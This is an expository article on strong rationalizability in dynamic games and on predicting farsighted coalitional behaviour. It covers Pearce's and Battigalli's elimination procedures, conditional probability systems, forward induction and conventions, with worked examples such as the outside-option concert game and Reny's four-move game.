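# Strong rationalizability in dynamic games and its use to predict farsighted play

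## Farsighted choice, dynamic games and preferences: what the method needs

Strong rationalizability is a method from game theory for predicting what people will do in a situation that unfolds move by move. The analyst lists every plan that each person could follow, removes the plans that no sensible belief about the others would support, and repeats this with the plans that remain. The method assumes that people interpret each other's past moves as rational choices whenever they can. David Pearce introduced the idea in 1984, and Pierpaolo Battigalli redefined it in 1997. Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2004), in *Rationalizability for Social Environments*, applied it to groups to predict which alliances or agreements will last when everyone can look several moves ahead. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, rebuilt their approach so that it needs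 less information about what people want.

A coalition here is any set of individuals who can act together, including a single person. A coalition that can change the situation has to consider what others will do next, but older theories mostly ignore this. The best known of them, the core, consists of the outcomes that no coalition can change in a way that makes all its members better off. Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, point out that this treats every deviation as one-shot, although other coalitions may well respond to it.

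### Social environments

Chwe (1994), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, studied coalitions that take account of the reaction to their move, the reaction to that reaction, and so on without limit. Chwe's framework, which later authors call a social environment, consists of a set of individuals, a set of outcomes, the individuals' preferences over those outcomes, and an effectiveness relation for each coalition, which specifies what that coalition can change. The notation x →S y means that coalition S can replace x with y when x is the status quo (the outcome currently in place). If S does so, y becomes the new status quo, which another coalition may be able to replace. A status quo that nobody changes becomes final.

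Herings and colleagues put no restrictions on these relations. Some coalitions may have no moves, and a coalition that can go from x to y may be unable to go back. They do assume that everyone sees every move, and that people care only about the final outcome, not the route or the time it takes. The second assumption is convenient, but it ignores what people gain or lose along the way. For example, a company may cut its price because it expects to earn two years of extra profit before its rival responds. Other models run in real time and count the whole stream of payoffs.

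The list of who can change what also needs care. Dutta and Vohra trace the idea of farsighted coalitions to John Harsanyi, who in 1974 let a coalition choose, within limits, the payoffs of outsiders as well as those of its own members. This makes no difference in a one-step theory like the core, but it can change the prediction a great deal once coalitions look ahead. An analyst who gives coalitions too many powers may therefore make confident predictions that rely on moves nobody could really make.

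The following environment has two individuals and three outcomes. It is a shortened version of an example from Herings and colleagues, with some of the payoffs changed. The numbers in brackets are the payoffs of individual 1 and individual 2, in that order.

x0 (1, 1) —{1}→ x1 (2, 0) —{2}→ x2 (0, 1)

At the status quo, x0, each individual gets a payoff of 1. Individual 1, acting alone, can replace x0 with x1, where individual 1 gets 2 and individual 2 gets 0. Individual 2 can then move from x1 to x2, where individual 1 gets 0 and individual 2 gets 1. Neither move can be reversed. For example, individual 1 could be a country that can leave a fishing treaty, and individual 2 a neighbour that can then close its ports.

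A myopic individual compares the status quo only with the outcome of the next move. If individual 1 is myopic, she compares 1 at x0 with 2 at x1 and moves. Individual 2 then moves as well, preferring 1 at x2 to 0 at x1, which leaves individual 1 with 0, worse off than at the start. A farsighted individual compares the status quo with the final outcome. Since individual 2 gains by moving from x1 to x2, the final outcome of leaving x0 would be x2, so a farsighted individual 1 stays at x0.

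Foresight can also lead someone to make a move they would otherwise avoid. Suppose the payoffs were (0, 0) at x1 and (2, 1) at x2. A myopic individual 1 would stay put because moving to x1 brings a loss, but a farsighted one would accept the temporary loss, foreseeing that individual 2 will then move to x2.

People may also look only part of the way ahead. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) models countries that look a fixed number of steps ahead, where a country that looks one step ahead is myopic. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) applies the logic of the diagram to voting rules. A group may reject a rule it prefers to the current one because the new rule could lead to something worse. In that model, forward-looking voters keep some rules that voters who look only one step ahead would replace.

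In the diagram, individual 2 has only one available move, so predicting what individual 2 will do takes little theory. Dutta and Vohra give a case that takes more. Player 1 can replace a with b, after which player 2 can replace b with either c or d, both of them final. Player 1 would gain by ending at c but not at d, and player 2 prefers d. Under one well-known concept, the farsighted stable set, a is unstable because there is a chain of moves from a to c in which everyone who moves gains in the end. But player 2 would choose d instead of c. Looking ahead is useful only with a decent theory of what the next mover will choose, which game theory can provide.

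### The vocabulary of dynamic games

A dynamic game fully specifies who can move at each point, what they know when they move, and how much each possible ending is worth to each player. A social environment leaves open what happens when several coalitions want to move at once. Herings and colleagues resolve this by turning the environment into a dynamic game in which individuals agree to or block each possible move.

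We can explain most of the terms with an example from *Sequential Games* (2026), the second part of the textbook *Game Theory* by Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025). Ann first chooses "in" or "out". If she chooses "out", the game ends and both players get 2. If she chooses "in", she and Bob simultaneously choose between two concerts, Bach and Stravinsky. Both would rather go together than apart, but Ann prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

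| Ann's plan | Bob chooses Bach | Bob chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In, then Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In, then Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A history is a sequence of moves that the rules allow, such as Ann going in. A terminal history is one that ends the game, such as Ann going out, or Ann going in and both choosing Bach. This game has five terminal histories.

A strategy is a plan with a move for every history at which the player might have to choose, including histories that the plan itself prevents. By this definition, Ann has four strategies: "in, then Bach", "in, then Stravinsky", "out, but Bach if I were in", and "out, but Stravinsky if I were in". The table has only three rows because the two plans that begin with "out" always lead to the same result. Guarino merges plans like these and calls the merged plan a "strategy". This saves work because the number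 of complete plans grows quickly with the number of histories. A player with two options at each of ten histories has 1,024 complete plans.

A pure strategy is one definite plan, such as Bob choosing Bach. A mixed strategy puts probabilities on pure strategies, as when Bob tosses a coin to choose between Bach and Stravinsky.

A conjecture is a player's probabilistic belief about the others' strategies. Ann might think that Bob will choose Bach with probability 0.7. A best response to a conjecture is a strategy with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. With Ann's conjecture, "in, then Bach" has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, more than the 2 she gets from staying out, so it is her best response. More generally, if Ann gives Bach probability q, the expected payoff of "in, then Bach" is 3q, which exceeds 2 only when q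 is above two thirds. "In, then Stravinsky" is never a best response, because Ann would get only 1 from it even if she were certain that Bob would choose Stravinsky.

Players revise their conjectures as they watch the game, usually by the ordinary rules of probability. But if Bob was certain that Ann would stay out and she goes in, he can't use these rules to revise his conjecture, because he had assigned probability zero to her move. Battigalli (2026), in *Rationalizability in Multistage games*, presents this as the reason why there is more than one way to extend the analysis of strategic thinking from simultaneous to dynamic games.

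Dominance lets an analyst compare strategies without knowing anyone's conjecture. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. For Ann, "out" strictly dominates "in, then Stravinsky", because she gets 2 for certain instead of 0 or 1. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and does better in at least one case. *Sequential Games* gives an example in which a firm decides whether to enter a market and, if it enters, the incumbent either fights a price war or acquiesces. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, a price war gives −1 to the firm and 0 to the incumbent, while acquiescence gives 1 to each. For the incumbent, acquiescing weakly dominates fighting, because both plans earn 2 if the firm stays out, but after entry acquiescing earns 1 and fighting earns 0.

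The entry game also illustrates backward induction, which means working out what the player at the last decision would choose, then using that to settle the decision before it. The incumbent would acquiesce, so the firm enters. Forward induction treats earlier moves as evidence about later ones. When Bob sees Ann go in, he knows she gave up a sure 2. She could get more than that only by choosing Bach, so he should expect Bach and choose it himself. If Ann foresees this, she goes in and gets 3. Guarino quotes a 1986 paper in which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens imagine the player making this argument aloud: "I had the opportunity to get 2 for sure". Backward induction does not settle this game. Once Ann is in, neither player has a reason to switch alone if both choose Bach or both choose Stravinsky, and if Ann expects Stravinsky she should stay out.

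Forward induction depends on Bob taking Ann's move as deliberate. If he thinks she went in by mistake, he learns nothing from the 2 she gave up. Strong rationalizability assumes that a player's moves are deliberate as long as some rational plan could explain them.

### Rankings and Bernoulli utilities

Ann's threshold of two thirds depends on the exact payoffs. If Bach with Bob were worth 10 to her instead of 3, she would go in whenever q was above one fifth, even though she would still rank the endings in the same order.

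A ranking gives only the order of a person's preferences over outcomes. It is complete, meaning the person can compare any two outcomes (ties are allowed), and transitive, meaning someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A Bernoulli utility assigns a number to each outcome, and the person chooses between risky options by comparing the expected values of those numbers.

In the diagram, individual 1 ranks x1 first, x0 second and x2 last. Two hypothetical people in individual 1's position, Ines and Tom, both have this ranking. Ines's Bernoulli utilities are 10 for x1, 8 for x0 and 0 for x2, while Tom's are 10, 3 and 0. Neither knows individual 2's preferences, and both think individual 2 is as likely to stop at x1 as to move on to x2. Leaving x0 is then a lottery with equal chances of x1 and x2, so its expected utility is 5 for both of them. Ines stays because x0 gives her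 8, and Tom moves because it gives him only 3.

The numbers in a Bernoulli utility are partly arbitrary. Ines could double all of hers and add 5 without changing any of her choices. Theorists call a Bernoulli utility unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that u can be replaced with au + b for any positive a and any b. Other changes affect her choices even if they keep the order of the numbers. If she squares her utilities, she gets 100, 64 and 0, and she would leave x0 if the chance of ending at x1 was above 64 percent, rather than above 80 percent as with the original numbers.

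Battigalli and colleagues use "von Neumann–Morgenstern utility" for what Guarino calls a Bernoulli utility, while Guarino uses it for the function that gives the expected utility of a lottery.

If Ines and Tom were both certain that individual 2 would move on, they would compare x0 with x2, and their shared ranking would determine their choice. Their attitudes to risk matter when they are unsure where a move will lead. Herings and colleagues give every individual a Bernoulli utility, whereas most work on social environments, including Guarino's, starts from rankings. There is a good argument for rankings. The usual analysis assumes that everybody knows everybody else's preferences, which Battigalli and colleagues describe as often far-fetched, and it seems even harder to believe that everybody knows everybody else's attitude to risk. But an analyst who has only rankings can't distinguish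 Ines from Tom, who rank the outcomes the same way but differ in their attitudes to risk.

### The order of work

Applying the method takes six steps, and the diagram is small enough to go through all of them.

1. Describe the environment: the individuals, the outcomes, the status quo and who can replace what with what.
2. Build the dynamic game. Individual 1 agrees to or blocks the move to x1, and if x1 comes about, individual 2 agrees to or blocks the move to x2.
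3. Choose what to assume about preferences. Here rankings will do, provided that everyone knows them.
4. Eliminate strategies. At x1 individual 2 does better by moving on, so the strategy of blocking goes. After that individual 1 can only lose by leaving x0, so the strategy of leaving goes too.
5. Read off the outcomes that the remaining strategies produce. In this case there is only one, x0.
6. Check the answer by changing the assumptions that seem least certain. Suppose individual 2 got 0 at x2 instead of 1. Individual 2 would then be indifferent at x1 and might do either thing, and individual 1's choice would depend on a conjecture and on an attitude to risk. No strategy would go, and all three outcomes would remain possible.

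## How strong rationalizability is computed

Bob's choice of concert depends on what he thinks Ann is about to do, and he may have been certain that she would stay out. The analyst therefore has to describe what players believe at every point of the game, including points they did not expect to reach.

Older papers call strong rationalizability "extensive-form rationalizability". *Interactive Epistemology in Simple Dynamic Games with a Continuum of Strategies* (Battigalli, Beneduci and Tebaldi, 2018) explains that the newer name distinguishes the concept from weaker versions of the same idea.

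### Conjectures throughout the game

A conditional probability system is a list of conjectures, one for each of a player's information sets. An information set is a group of histories the player can't tell apart. If everyone sees every past move, as Herings and colleagues assume, each information set is a single history.

The conjectures have to meet two conditions. The first is that a player gives zero probability to strategies that the play so far has ruled out. Once Ann has chosen "in", Bob can't believe that she is following a plan that begins with "out".

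The second condition is the chain rule, which links the conjectures to each other. Take two histories g and h such that every strategy of the others that allows h also allows g. Then for any set E of strategies that allow h,

μ(E | g) = μ(E | h) × μ(h | g)

Here μ(E | g) is the probability the player assigns at g to the strategies in E, and μ(h | g) is the probability the player assigns at g to the others following strategies that allow h.

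Suppose Bob initially believes that Ann will stay out with probability 0.9, go in and choose Bach with probability 0.08, and go in and choose Stravinsky with probability 0.02. The probability that she goes in is 0.1, so after seeing her go in he must assign probability 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8 to Bach. If he is initially certain that she will stay out, both sides of the equation are zero and the chain rule does not determine his new conjecture. Strong rationalizability adds restrictions for this case.

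The chain rule can also link histories on different branches. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, describe a game in which Isa goes left or right while Joe simultaneously quits or continues. If Joe continues, Isa learns the same thing about him whichever way she went, so the chain rule requires her to hold the same conjecture about him either way. They prove that dropping this requirement, and applying the chain rule only along each path of play, does not change which strategies are strongly rationalizable. A strategy that takes Isa left never brings her to the history where she went right, so her beliefs there don't affect whether the strategy is a good one.

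### Sequential best responses

A strategy is a sequential best response to a conditional probability system if, at every history the strategy allows, no other strategy that allows that history has a higher expected payoff given the player's conjecture there.

This is stricter than requiring a best response only at the start. In the entry game, an incumbent who is certain that the firm will stay out expects the same payoff whether it plans to fight or to acquiesce. But neither plan prevents the firm from entering, so the analyst also has to test both plans after entry. Fighting fails that test whatever the incumbent believed at the start.

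A strategy doesn't have to pass the test at histories it rules out, so the analyst can still merge Ann's two strategies that begin with "out". A stricter definition tests a strategy at every history, even those it rules out. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili show that the choice of definition doesn't affect behaviour, because any strategy that passes the weaker test leads to the same moves as some strategy that passes the stricter one.

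### Pearce's procedure

Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what one can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and the information they have. For dynamic games the answer is a procedure that removes strategies in rounds. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, states it in a slightly simplified form, which works like this:

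1. List every strategy of every player.
2. Test each strategy on the list. It passes if there is a conditional probability system that justifies it at every history that both the strategy and the others' listed strategies allow. At each of these histories, the player must be certain that the others are using listed strategies, and none of the player's own listed strategies may have a higher expected payoff from there on.
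3. When every strategy of every player has had its test, remove all the failures at once.
4. Repeat with the shorter list until a round removes nothing.

In a finite game the procedure stops after a finite number of rounds, and every player always has at least one strategy left.

### The outside-option game, round by round

The game with the two concerts is known as the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. Its payoffs are (2, 2) if Ann stays out, (3, 1) if both choose Bach, (1, 3) if both choose Stravinsky, and (0, 0) otherwise.

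In round 1, the players can believe anything about each other. Ann's "in, then Stravinsky" fails because "out" strictly dominates it. Her other two strategies pass. "In, then Bach" is best if she thinks Bob will choose Bach with a probability above two thirds, and "out" is best if she thinks the probability is lower. Both of Bob's strategies also pass. If Ann goes in, Bach is best for him if he thinks she will choose it with a probability above three quarters, and Stravinsky is best if he thinks the probability is lower.

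In round 2, Bob has to explain Ann's move using the strategies she has left. The only one in which she goes in is "in, then Bach". So if she goes in, he has to be certain that she will choose Bach, even if he was certain before that she would stay out. Choosing Bach earns him 1 and Stravinsky earns him 0, so Stravinsky is eliminated. Ann loses no strategies in this round, because both of Bob's strategies survived round 1 and she may still expect either.

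In round 3, Ann is certain that Bob will choose Bach. Going in earns her 3, so "out" is eliminated. Bob's inference is the same as in round 2. Round 4 removes nothing, but at the start of the game Bob now expects Ann to go in, so her move no longer surprises him.

| After round | Ann's remaining strategies | Bob's remaining strategies | What Bob has to believe in that round if Ann goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
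| 1 | Out; in, then Bach | Bach; Stravinsky | Nothing in particular |
| 2 | Out; in, then Bach | Bach | Ann will choose Bach |
| 3 | In, then Bach | Bach | Ann will choose Bach |

Many papers label Ann's choices T and D and Bob's choices L and R, with T and L standing for Bach. In that notation, the answer is (in, T; L).

### Ordinary rationalizability on the same game

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984) proposed ordinary rationalizability, a simpler concept that ignores the order of moves. A strategy survives if it is a best response, judged once at the start, to some conjecture about the others' remaining strategies. With two players, this amounts to repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies from the payoff table.

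In the outside-option game, ordinary rationalizability first eliminates Ann's "in, then Stravinsky", as before, but then the elimination stops. Bob may be certain that Ann will stay out. He then expects to get 2 whichever concert he plans to choose, so Stravinsky is a best response. And as long as Bob may choose Stravinsky, Ann may stay out. Ordinary rationalizability therefore allows three outcomes: Ann stays out, both go to Bach, or Ann goes in and ends up at Bach while Bob is at Stravinsky. Strong rationalizability allows only the outcome in which both go to Bach.

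Testing strategies at every history would not close this gap. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, consider players who are rational and certain of each other's rationality when the game begins, but may change their minds later. Bob can then be certain at the start that Ann will stay out. If she comes in, he can conclude that she is irrational and will choose Stravinsky, so he should choose Stravinsky too. If Ann expects this, she should stay out. Strong rationalizability excludes this reasoning because Ann's move has a rational explanation, "in, then Bach", and Bob has to use it.

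### Histories that no surviving strategy reaches

Sometimes the procedure removes every strategy that could lead to some history. Battigalli and Siniscalchi discuss a game by Philip Reny in which this happens. Ann and Bob take turns, starting with Ann, for at most four moves. On each turn, the player either stops the game or continues.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
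| Ann stops at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Bob continues at move 4 | 4 | 0 |

After merging equivalent plans, each player has three strategies: "stop", "continue, then stop" and "continue twice".

Round 1 removes Ann's "continue, then stop", which earns her at most 2, while stopping at once earns her 3. It also removes Bob's "continue twice", because at move 4 he gets 3 by stopping and 0 by continuing. Ann's "continue twice" survives, since she might hope that Bob will continue to the end, which would give her 4.

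In round 2 Ann can no longer hope for that, so "continue twice" is eliminated and only "stop" remains. In the same round, Bob has to decide what to do if he reaches move 2. Of the strategies Ann had left after round 1, only "continue twice" leads there. He therefore expects her to continue again at move 3, so he can get 3 by continuing at move 2 and stopping at move 4. Stopping at move 2 would give him only 2, so his "stop" is eliminated.

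Ann's only remaining strategy is to stop at once, so move 2 should never be reached. Pearce's procedure applies no further tests there, and Bob keeps "continue, then stop" because earlier rounds removed his other strategies. But the procedure doesn't directly specify what Bob would believe if Ann continued anyway.

This was one of Battigalli's reasons for reformulating the definition. Critics, including Reny and Kaushik Basu, had objected that the theory seemed to assume players keep believing in each other's rationality at points that rational players would never reach. Battigalli also thought that Pearce's definition was hard to understand and awkward to use in proofs, and noted that most textbooks of the time covered ordinary rationalizability but left this version out.

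Battigalli's version restricts beliefs and does not need to delete strategies, so each round tests all strategies again, including those that failed before. Call the full list of strategies list 0, and the strategies that pass round k list k. A strategy is on list n if it is a sequential best response to a conditional probability system in which, for every k below n and at every history that the others' strategies on list k allow, the player is certain that the others are using strategies from list k.

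Since each list is contained in the one before it, the condition requires a player at each history to give all the probability to strategies on the latest list of the others' strategies that allows that history. Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Rationality Orderings and the Best Rationalization Principle*, calls the underlying idea the best rationalization principle, which says that a player attributes to the others the highest degree of rationality that fits what they have done.

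Bob reaches move 2 of Reny's game only if Ann continued at move 1. List 2 for Ann contains only "stop", which is inconsistent with this, but list 1 also contains "continue twice", which is consistent with it. Bob therefore no longer believes that Ann has worked out what he would do at move 4, but he still believes that she is rational and expects her to continue at move 3. Backward induction instead predicts that Ann would stop at move 3, so Bob would stop at move 2. Both methods predict that Ann stops at move 1.

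The example also shows why the condition has to cover every earlier list. If Bob only had to respect list 2, he could believe anything at move 2, since list 2 doesn't allow that history. He might then expect Ann to stop at move 3, and his "stop" would come back in round 3. Pearce's procedure avoids this because eliminated strategies can't return. Battigalli and Siniscalchi combine the two approaches by requiring a strategy to have survived the previous round, so that new conjectures only have to respect the latest list. Battigalli, Beneduci and Tebaldi caution that if the analyst also restricts beliefs in other ways, this simplification is safe only for certain restrictions, and otherwise the conjectures have to respect every list.

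At some histories the analyst has to go back to list 0. Suppose staying out were worth 4 to Ann in the outside-option game. Both of her plans to go in would fail in round 1, because going in earns at most 3. If she went in anyway, Bob could believe anything about which concert she would choose, so both of his strategies would survive. He would still have to choose a best reply to his belief, so if a third concert always gave him less than Bach, his plan to choose it would not survive.

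With three or more players, the condition treats a player's opponents as a group. If one opponent makes a move that no strategy on list 2 allows, the player no longer has to believe that any of them is using a strategy from list 2, even those who have made only moves that list 2 allows.

Battigalli proves that the two versions keep the same strategies in every round. The difficult part is showing that a strategy that passes Pearce's test also passes the new one. At histories that the others' remaining strategies allow, the proof uses the conjectures that justified the strategy in the current round, and at all other histories it uses those from the round before. The combined list of conjectures still obeys the updating rule. The new test also compares the strategy with strategies that failed earlier, but this makes no difference, because at least one best response to these conjectures is always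 among the surviving strategies.

### The dominance shortcut

Finding a conjecture that justifies a strategy can take a lot of work, and showing that none exists can take even more. *Conditional dominance, rationalizability, and game forms* (Shimoji and Watson, 1998) gives a test that doesn't use conjectures. It checks each strategy at every history that both the strategy and the other players' remaining strategies allow. At each history, the test considers only the remaining strategies, of all players, that allow that history. If a mixed strategy made up of the player's own strategies strictly dominates the strategy at any of these histories, the strategy is removed. Repeating this until no more strategies can be removed is called iterated conditional dominance, and it leaves the same strategies as strong rationalizability.

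In the entry game, acquiescing only weakly dominates fighting at the start, but it strictly dominates fighting after entry, so the test removes the incumbent's plan to fight.

The analyst can test each history separately even though the chain rule ties the conjectures together. If no mixed strategy strictly dominates a strategy at the start, the strategy is a best response to some initial conjecture. At any later history to which that conjecture gives positive probability, the strategy is still a best response after updating, because otherwise the player could have improved on it from the start. If the conjecture gives a history zero probability, the player needs a new one there, and passing the test at that history guarantees that a suitable one exists.

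The test has to include mixed strategies, as an example from Guarino shows. Ann's payoff again comes first.

| Ann's plan | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| In, then top | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| In, then middle | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| In, then bottom | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Round 1 eliminates "out", because "in, then bottom" always earns Ann more. It also eliminates "in, then bottom", which earns her 1, because tossing a coin between top and middle gives her an expected payoff of 1.5 whatever Bob does. Neither top nor middle dominates bottom on its own, since top is worse than bottom if Bob chooses right and middle is worse if he chooses left. Bob now does better with left whether Ann chooses top or middle, so round 2 eliminates right. Against left, top earns Ann 3 and middle earns her 0, so round 3 eliminates middle, and only "in, then top" and left remain.

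An analyst who compared only pure strategies would keep bottom. Bob could then justify choosing right, and six combinations of strategies would remain instead of one. The comparison with the coin toss relies on Bernoulli utilities, so an analyst who has only rankings needs a different test, called B-dominance.

With three or more players, the shortcut matches the version of strong rationalizability in which a player may treat the others' choices as correlated. For example, Ann may think that Bob and Carol will either both agree to a move or both block it, without knowing which. Pearce's original definition requires players to treat the others' choices as independent, which can exclude more strategies. Battigalli shows that the two versions coincide in games where people move one at a time and see everything that has happened.

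### Common errors

In the outside-option game, the analyst has to take "out" into account when working out what happens after Ann goes in. Solving that last part of the game on its own, as someone used to backward induction may try to do, would leave both concerts possible. Guarino uses this game to show that removing strategies from the starting list can let others survive that would otherwise have been eliminated.

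The order in which strategies are removed also matters, as another of Guarino's examples shows. Chen and Micali (2012) point out that Shimoji and Watson's result is about maximal elimination, which removes every dominated strategy as soon as possible.

| Ann's plan | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses centre | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| In, then top | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
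| In, then bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

Under maximal elimination, round 1 removes Ann's "in, then top", which earns her at most 2, and Bob's "right", which always earns him less than "left". Round 2 removes "left", because Bob now expects "bottom" if he sees Ann go in, and so prefers "centre". It also removes "in, then bottom", which earns Ann only 1 without "right". Ann therefore stays out, and Bob would choose "centre" if she came in.

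If the analyst removes only right at first, and then only "in, then bottom", Bob would explain Ann's going in by "in, then top". He would therefore choose left, so the analyst would remove centre instead, and finally "in, then top". Ann stays out in both cases, but the prediction of what Bob would do if she went in is different. That prediction has to be right to explain why a player is afraid to make a move.

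Removing weakly dominated strategies is another shortcut that can give the wrong answer. It works in the outside-option game, because Bach weakly dominates Stravinsky for Bob once Ann's "in, then Stravinsky" has been removed. But strong rationalizability removes a strategy only if it does strictly worse at some history. Suppose two people decide simultaneously whether to agree to a change they both want, and it happens only if both agree. Agreeing weakly dominates blocking, but someone who is certain that the other will block loses nothing by blocking too, so blocking survives. In a game with a single simultaneous move like this one, strong rationalizability is the same as ordinary rationalizability. Herings and colleagues exclude such blocking by requiring cautious conjectures, which give some probability to every remaining strategy of the others, including agreeing.

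## What the procedure assumes about reasoning, and when its answer shifts

When Ann goes in, Bob infers that she will choose Bach, because he keeps believing she is rational as long as her moves are consistent with that. Battigalli and Siniscalchi call this attitude strong belief. A player strongly believes a statement if the player is certain of it at the start of the game and at every later history where it could still be true. The definition doesn't restrict what the player believes about the statement after a move contradicts it.

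A bolder statement can be easier to believe strongly than a weaker one. Take two statements about Ann: that she is rational, and that she is certain at the start that Bob would choose Stravinsky. Her going in is compatible with either statement alone, since a rational Ann goes in if she expects Bach, and an irrational Ann might go in whatever she expects. But it is not compatible with both, since a rational Ann who is certain of Stravinsky expects at most 1 from going in and would rather take the 2. So Bob can't strongly believe each statement separately, because after seeing her go in he would have to be certain of both. But he can strongly believe the single statement "Ann is rational and expects Stravinsky". If she goes in, that statement as a whole is refuted, and he is free to decide that she was irrational all along.

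### Rationality and common strong belief in rationality

Battigalli and Siniscalchi use strong belief to spell out what strong rationalizability takes for granted. They define a ladder of assumptions about each player:

- At level 0, the player is rational, which means following a sequential best response to some conditional probability system.
- At level 1, the player is also rational in the eyes of others where possible: everyone is at level 0 and strongly believes that the others are at level 0.
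- At level 2, everyone is at level 1 and strongly believes that the others are at level 1, and so on upwards.

All the levels together are called rationality and common strong belief in rationality. They prove that the strategies a player at level n could follow are exactly those that survive n + 1 rounds of strong rationalizability. In the game with the two concerts, a level 0 Ann never plans to go in and choose Stravinsky, a level 1 Bob chooses Bach if she goes in, and a level 2 Ann foresees this and goes in.

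The exact wording of the levels matters. In Reny's four-move game, a level 2 Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, and he also strongly believes the longer statement that she is rational and strongly believes in his rationality. If she continues at move 1, that refutes the longer statement, and he falls back on the shorter one. If the theory instead required him to strongly believe two separate statements, that Ann is rational and that she strongly believes in his rationality, he would have to be certain of both at move 2. He couldn't be, because together they imply that she would have stopped at move 1.

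The theorem also depends on which beliefs players could possibly hold. A type describes everything a player believes at each history about the others' strategies, their beliefs, their beliefs about beliefs, and so on. A type structure lists the types each player might be. The theorem holds when the type structure is complete, meaning that it contains a type for every conditional probability system a player could have about the others' strategies and types. Battigalli and Siniscalchi intend the theorem to help users judge whether the assumptions behind strong rationalizability are plausible in a particular situation, not to endorse strong rationalizability.

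### Battigalli's theorem and the reply off the path

A game has perfect information if players move one at a time and see every earlier move. It has no relevant ties if no player is indifferent between two terminal histories that their own choice decides between. Battigalli proved in 1997 that in games with both properties, strong rationalizability and backward induction lead to the same terminal history, a result known as Battigalli's theorem.

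Reny's game meets both conditions. Bob gets 0 both if Ann stops at once and if the two players continue to the end, but this tie is allowed because Ann's first move, not a choice of Bob's, separates the two endings. But the theorem does not cover a social environment in which individual 2 is indifferent between stopping at x1 and moving to x2.

The theorem guarantees that the two methods agree on where the game ends, but not on what would happen after a surprise. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show this by changing the payoffs in Reny's game to those of a more typical centipede, a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Ann's payoff is listed first.

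| How the game ends | Reny's game | More typical centipede |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Bob continues at move 4 | 4, 0 | 5, 3 |

Ann stops at once in both games, whichever method the analyst uses. If she continues anyway in the more typical centipede, she could reasonably be hoping that Bob will continue too, so that she can stop at move 3 and get 3. Bob therefore expects her to stop at move 3, which would leave him with 1, so he stops at move 2 to get 2. Backward induction also predicts that he stops at move 2.

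That hope can't explain Ann's move in Reny's game, where stopping at move 3 earns her less than stopping at once. The round-by-round elimination showed that Bob expects her to continue again and plans to continue too. Under backward induction he would stop, but either reply would deter Ann.

### Conventions that rule out some beliefs

People often come to a game with a shared history, and some beliefs never occur to them. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, model this with incomplete type structures. Their main example is a "lady's choice" convention in a version of the concert game where the man has the outside option. If the roles are swapped to fit Ann and Bob, everyone takes for granted that Bob will go for his favourite, Stravinsky, if he gets to choose.

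Ann is then certain of Stravinsky, so staying out is her only rational plan. If she goes in, Bob can't explain the move as rational, because it would be rational only if she expected Bach, and he is certain that she doesn't. He may now believe anything about which concert she will choose, so both of his strategies survive. The prediction is that Ann stays out, which strong rationalizability excludes when the type structure is complete. Ann and Bob are still rational and still strongly believe in each other's rationality at every level, so the predictions differ only because of which beliefs the players consider possible.

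Battigalli and Friedenberg also work out every prediction that some type structure could produce. Each one consists of a set of strategies for Ann and a set for Bob. For every strategy in a player's set, there has to be a conditional probability system that meets three conditions:

- The strategy is a sequential best response to it.
- It strongly believes that the other player is using a strategy in the other set.
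- Every other sequential best response to it is in the player's own set too.

The last condition is needed because a player with those beliefs could follow any of the best responses, and the other player has to allow for all of them. The concert game has three such pairs of sets. In one, Ann goes in and both choose Bach. In the other two, Ann stays out. If Ann went in, Bob would choose Stravinsky in one of these and might choose either concert in the other. None of the three conventions has Ann going in and ending up at a different concert from Bob.

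Conventions can also make the conclusion of Battigalli's theorem fail. In another of their examples, the players have the same interests. Ann can stop at once, which gives each player 2. If she continues and Bob stops, they each get less than 2, and if Bob continues and Ann stops at the last move, they get even less. If nobody stops, each gets 3, which is the backward induction outcome. But suppose a convention requires Ann to believe that Bob would stop. She then stops at once. If she continued instead, Bob would have to conclude that she is irrational, and he might stop for fear that she would stop at the last move. Ann's belief is therefore consistent with everything the players assume about each other's rationality, yet it leaves each of them with 2 instead of 3.

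Battigalli and Friedenberg prove that in two-player games with perfect information and no relevant ties, whatever the type structure, the predicted outcome is always that of some Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Conversely, any Nash equilibrium in pure strategies can be a prediction under some type structure, provided that its strategies would survive round 1. The analyst can therefore quickly test whether the type structure could matter by finding the Nash equilibrium outcomes. In Reny's game, the only one is that Ann stops at once, so no convention can change the prediction. The game with common interests has two, 2 each and 3 each, so the analyst needs to know something about the players' background.

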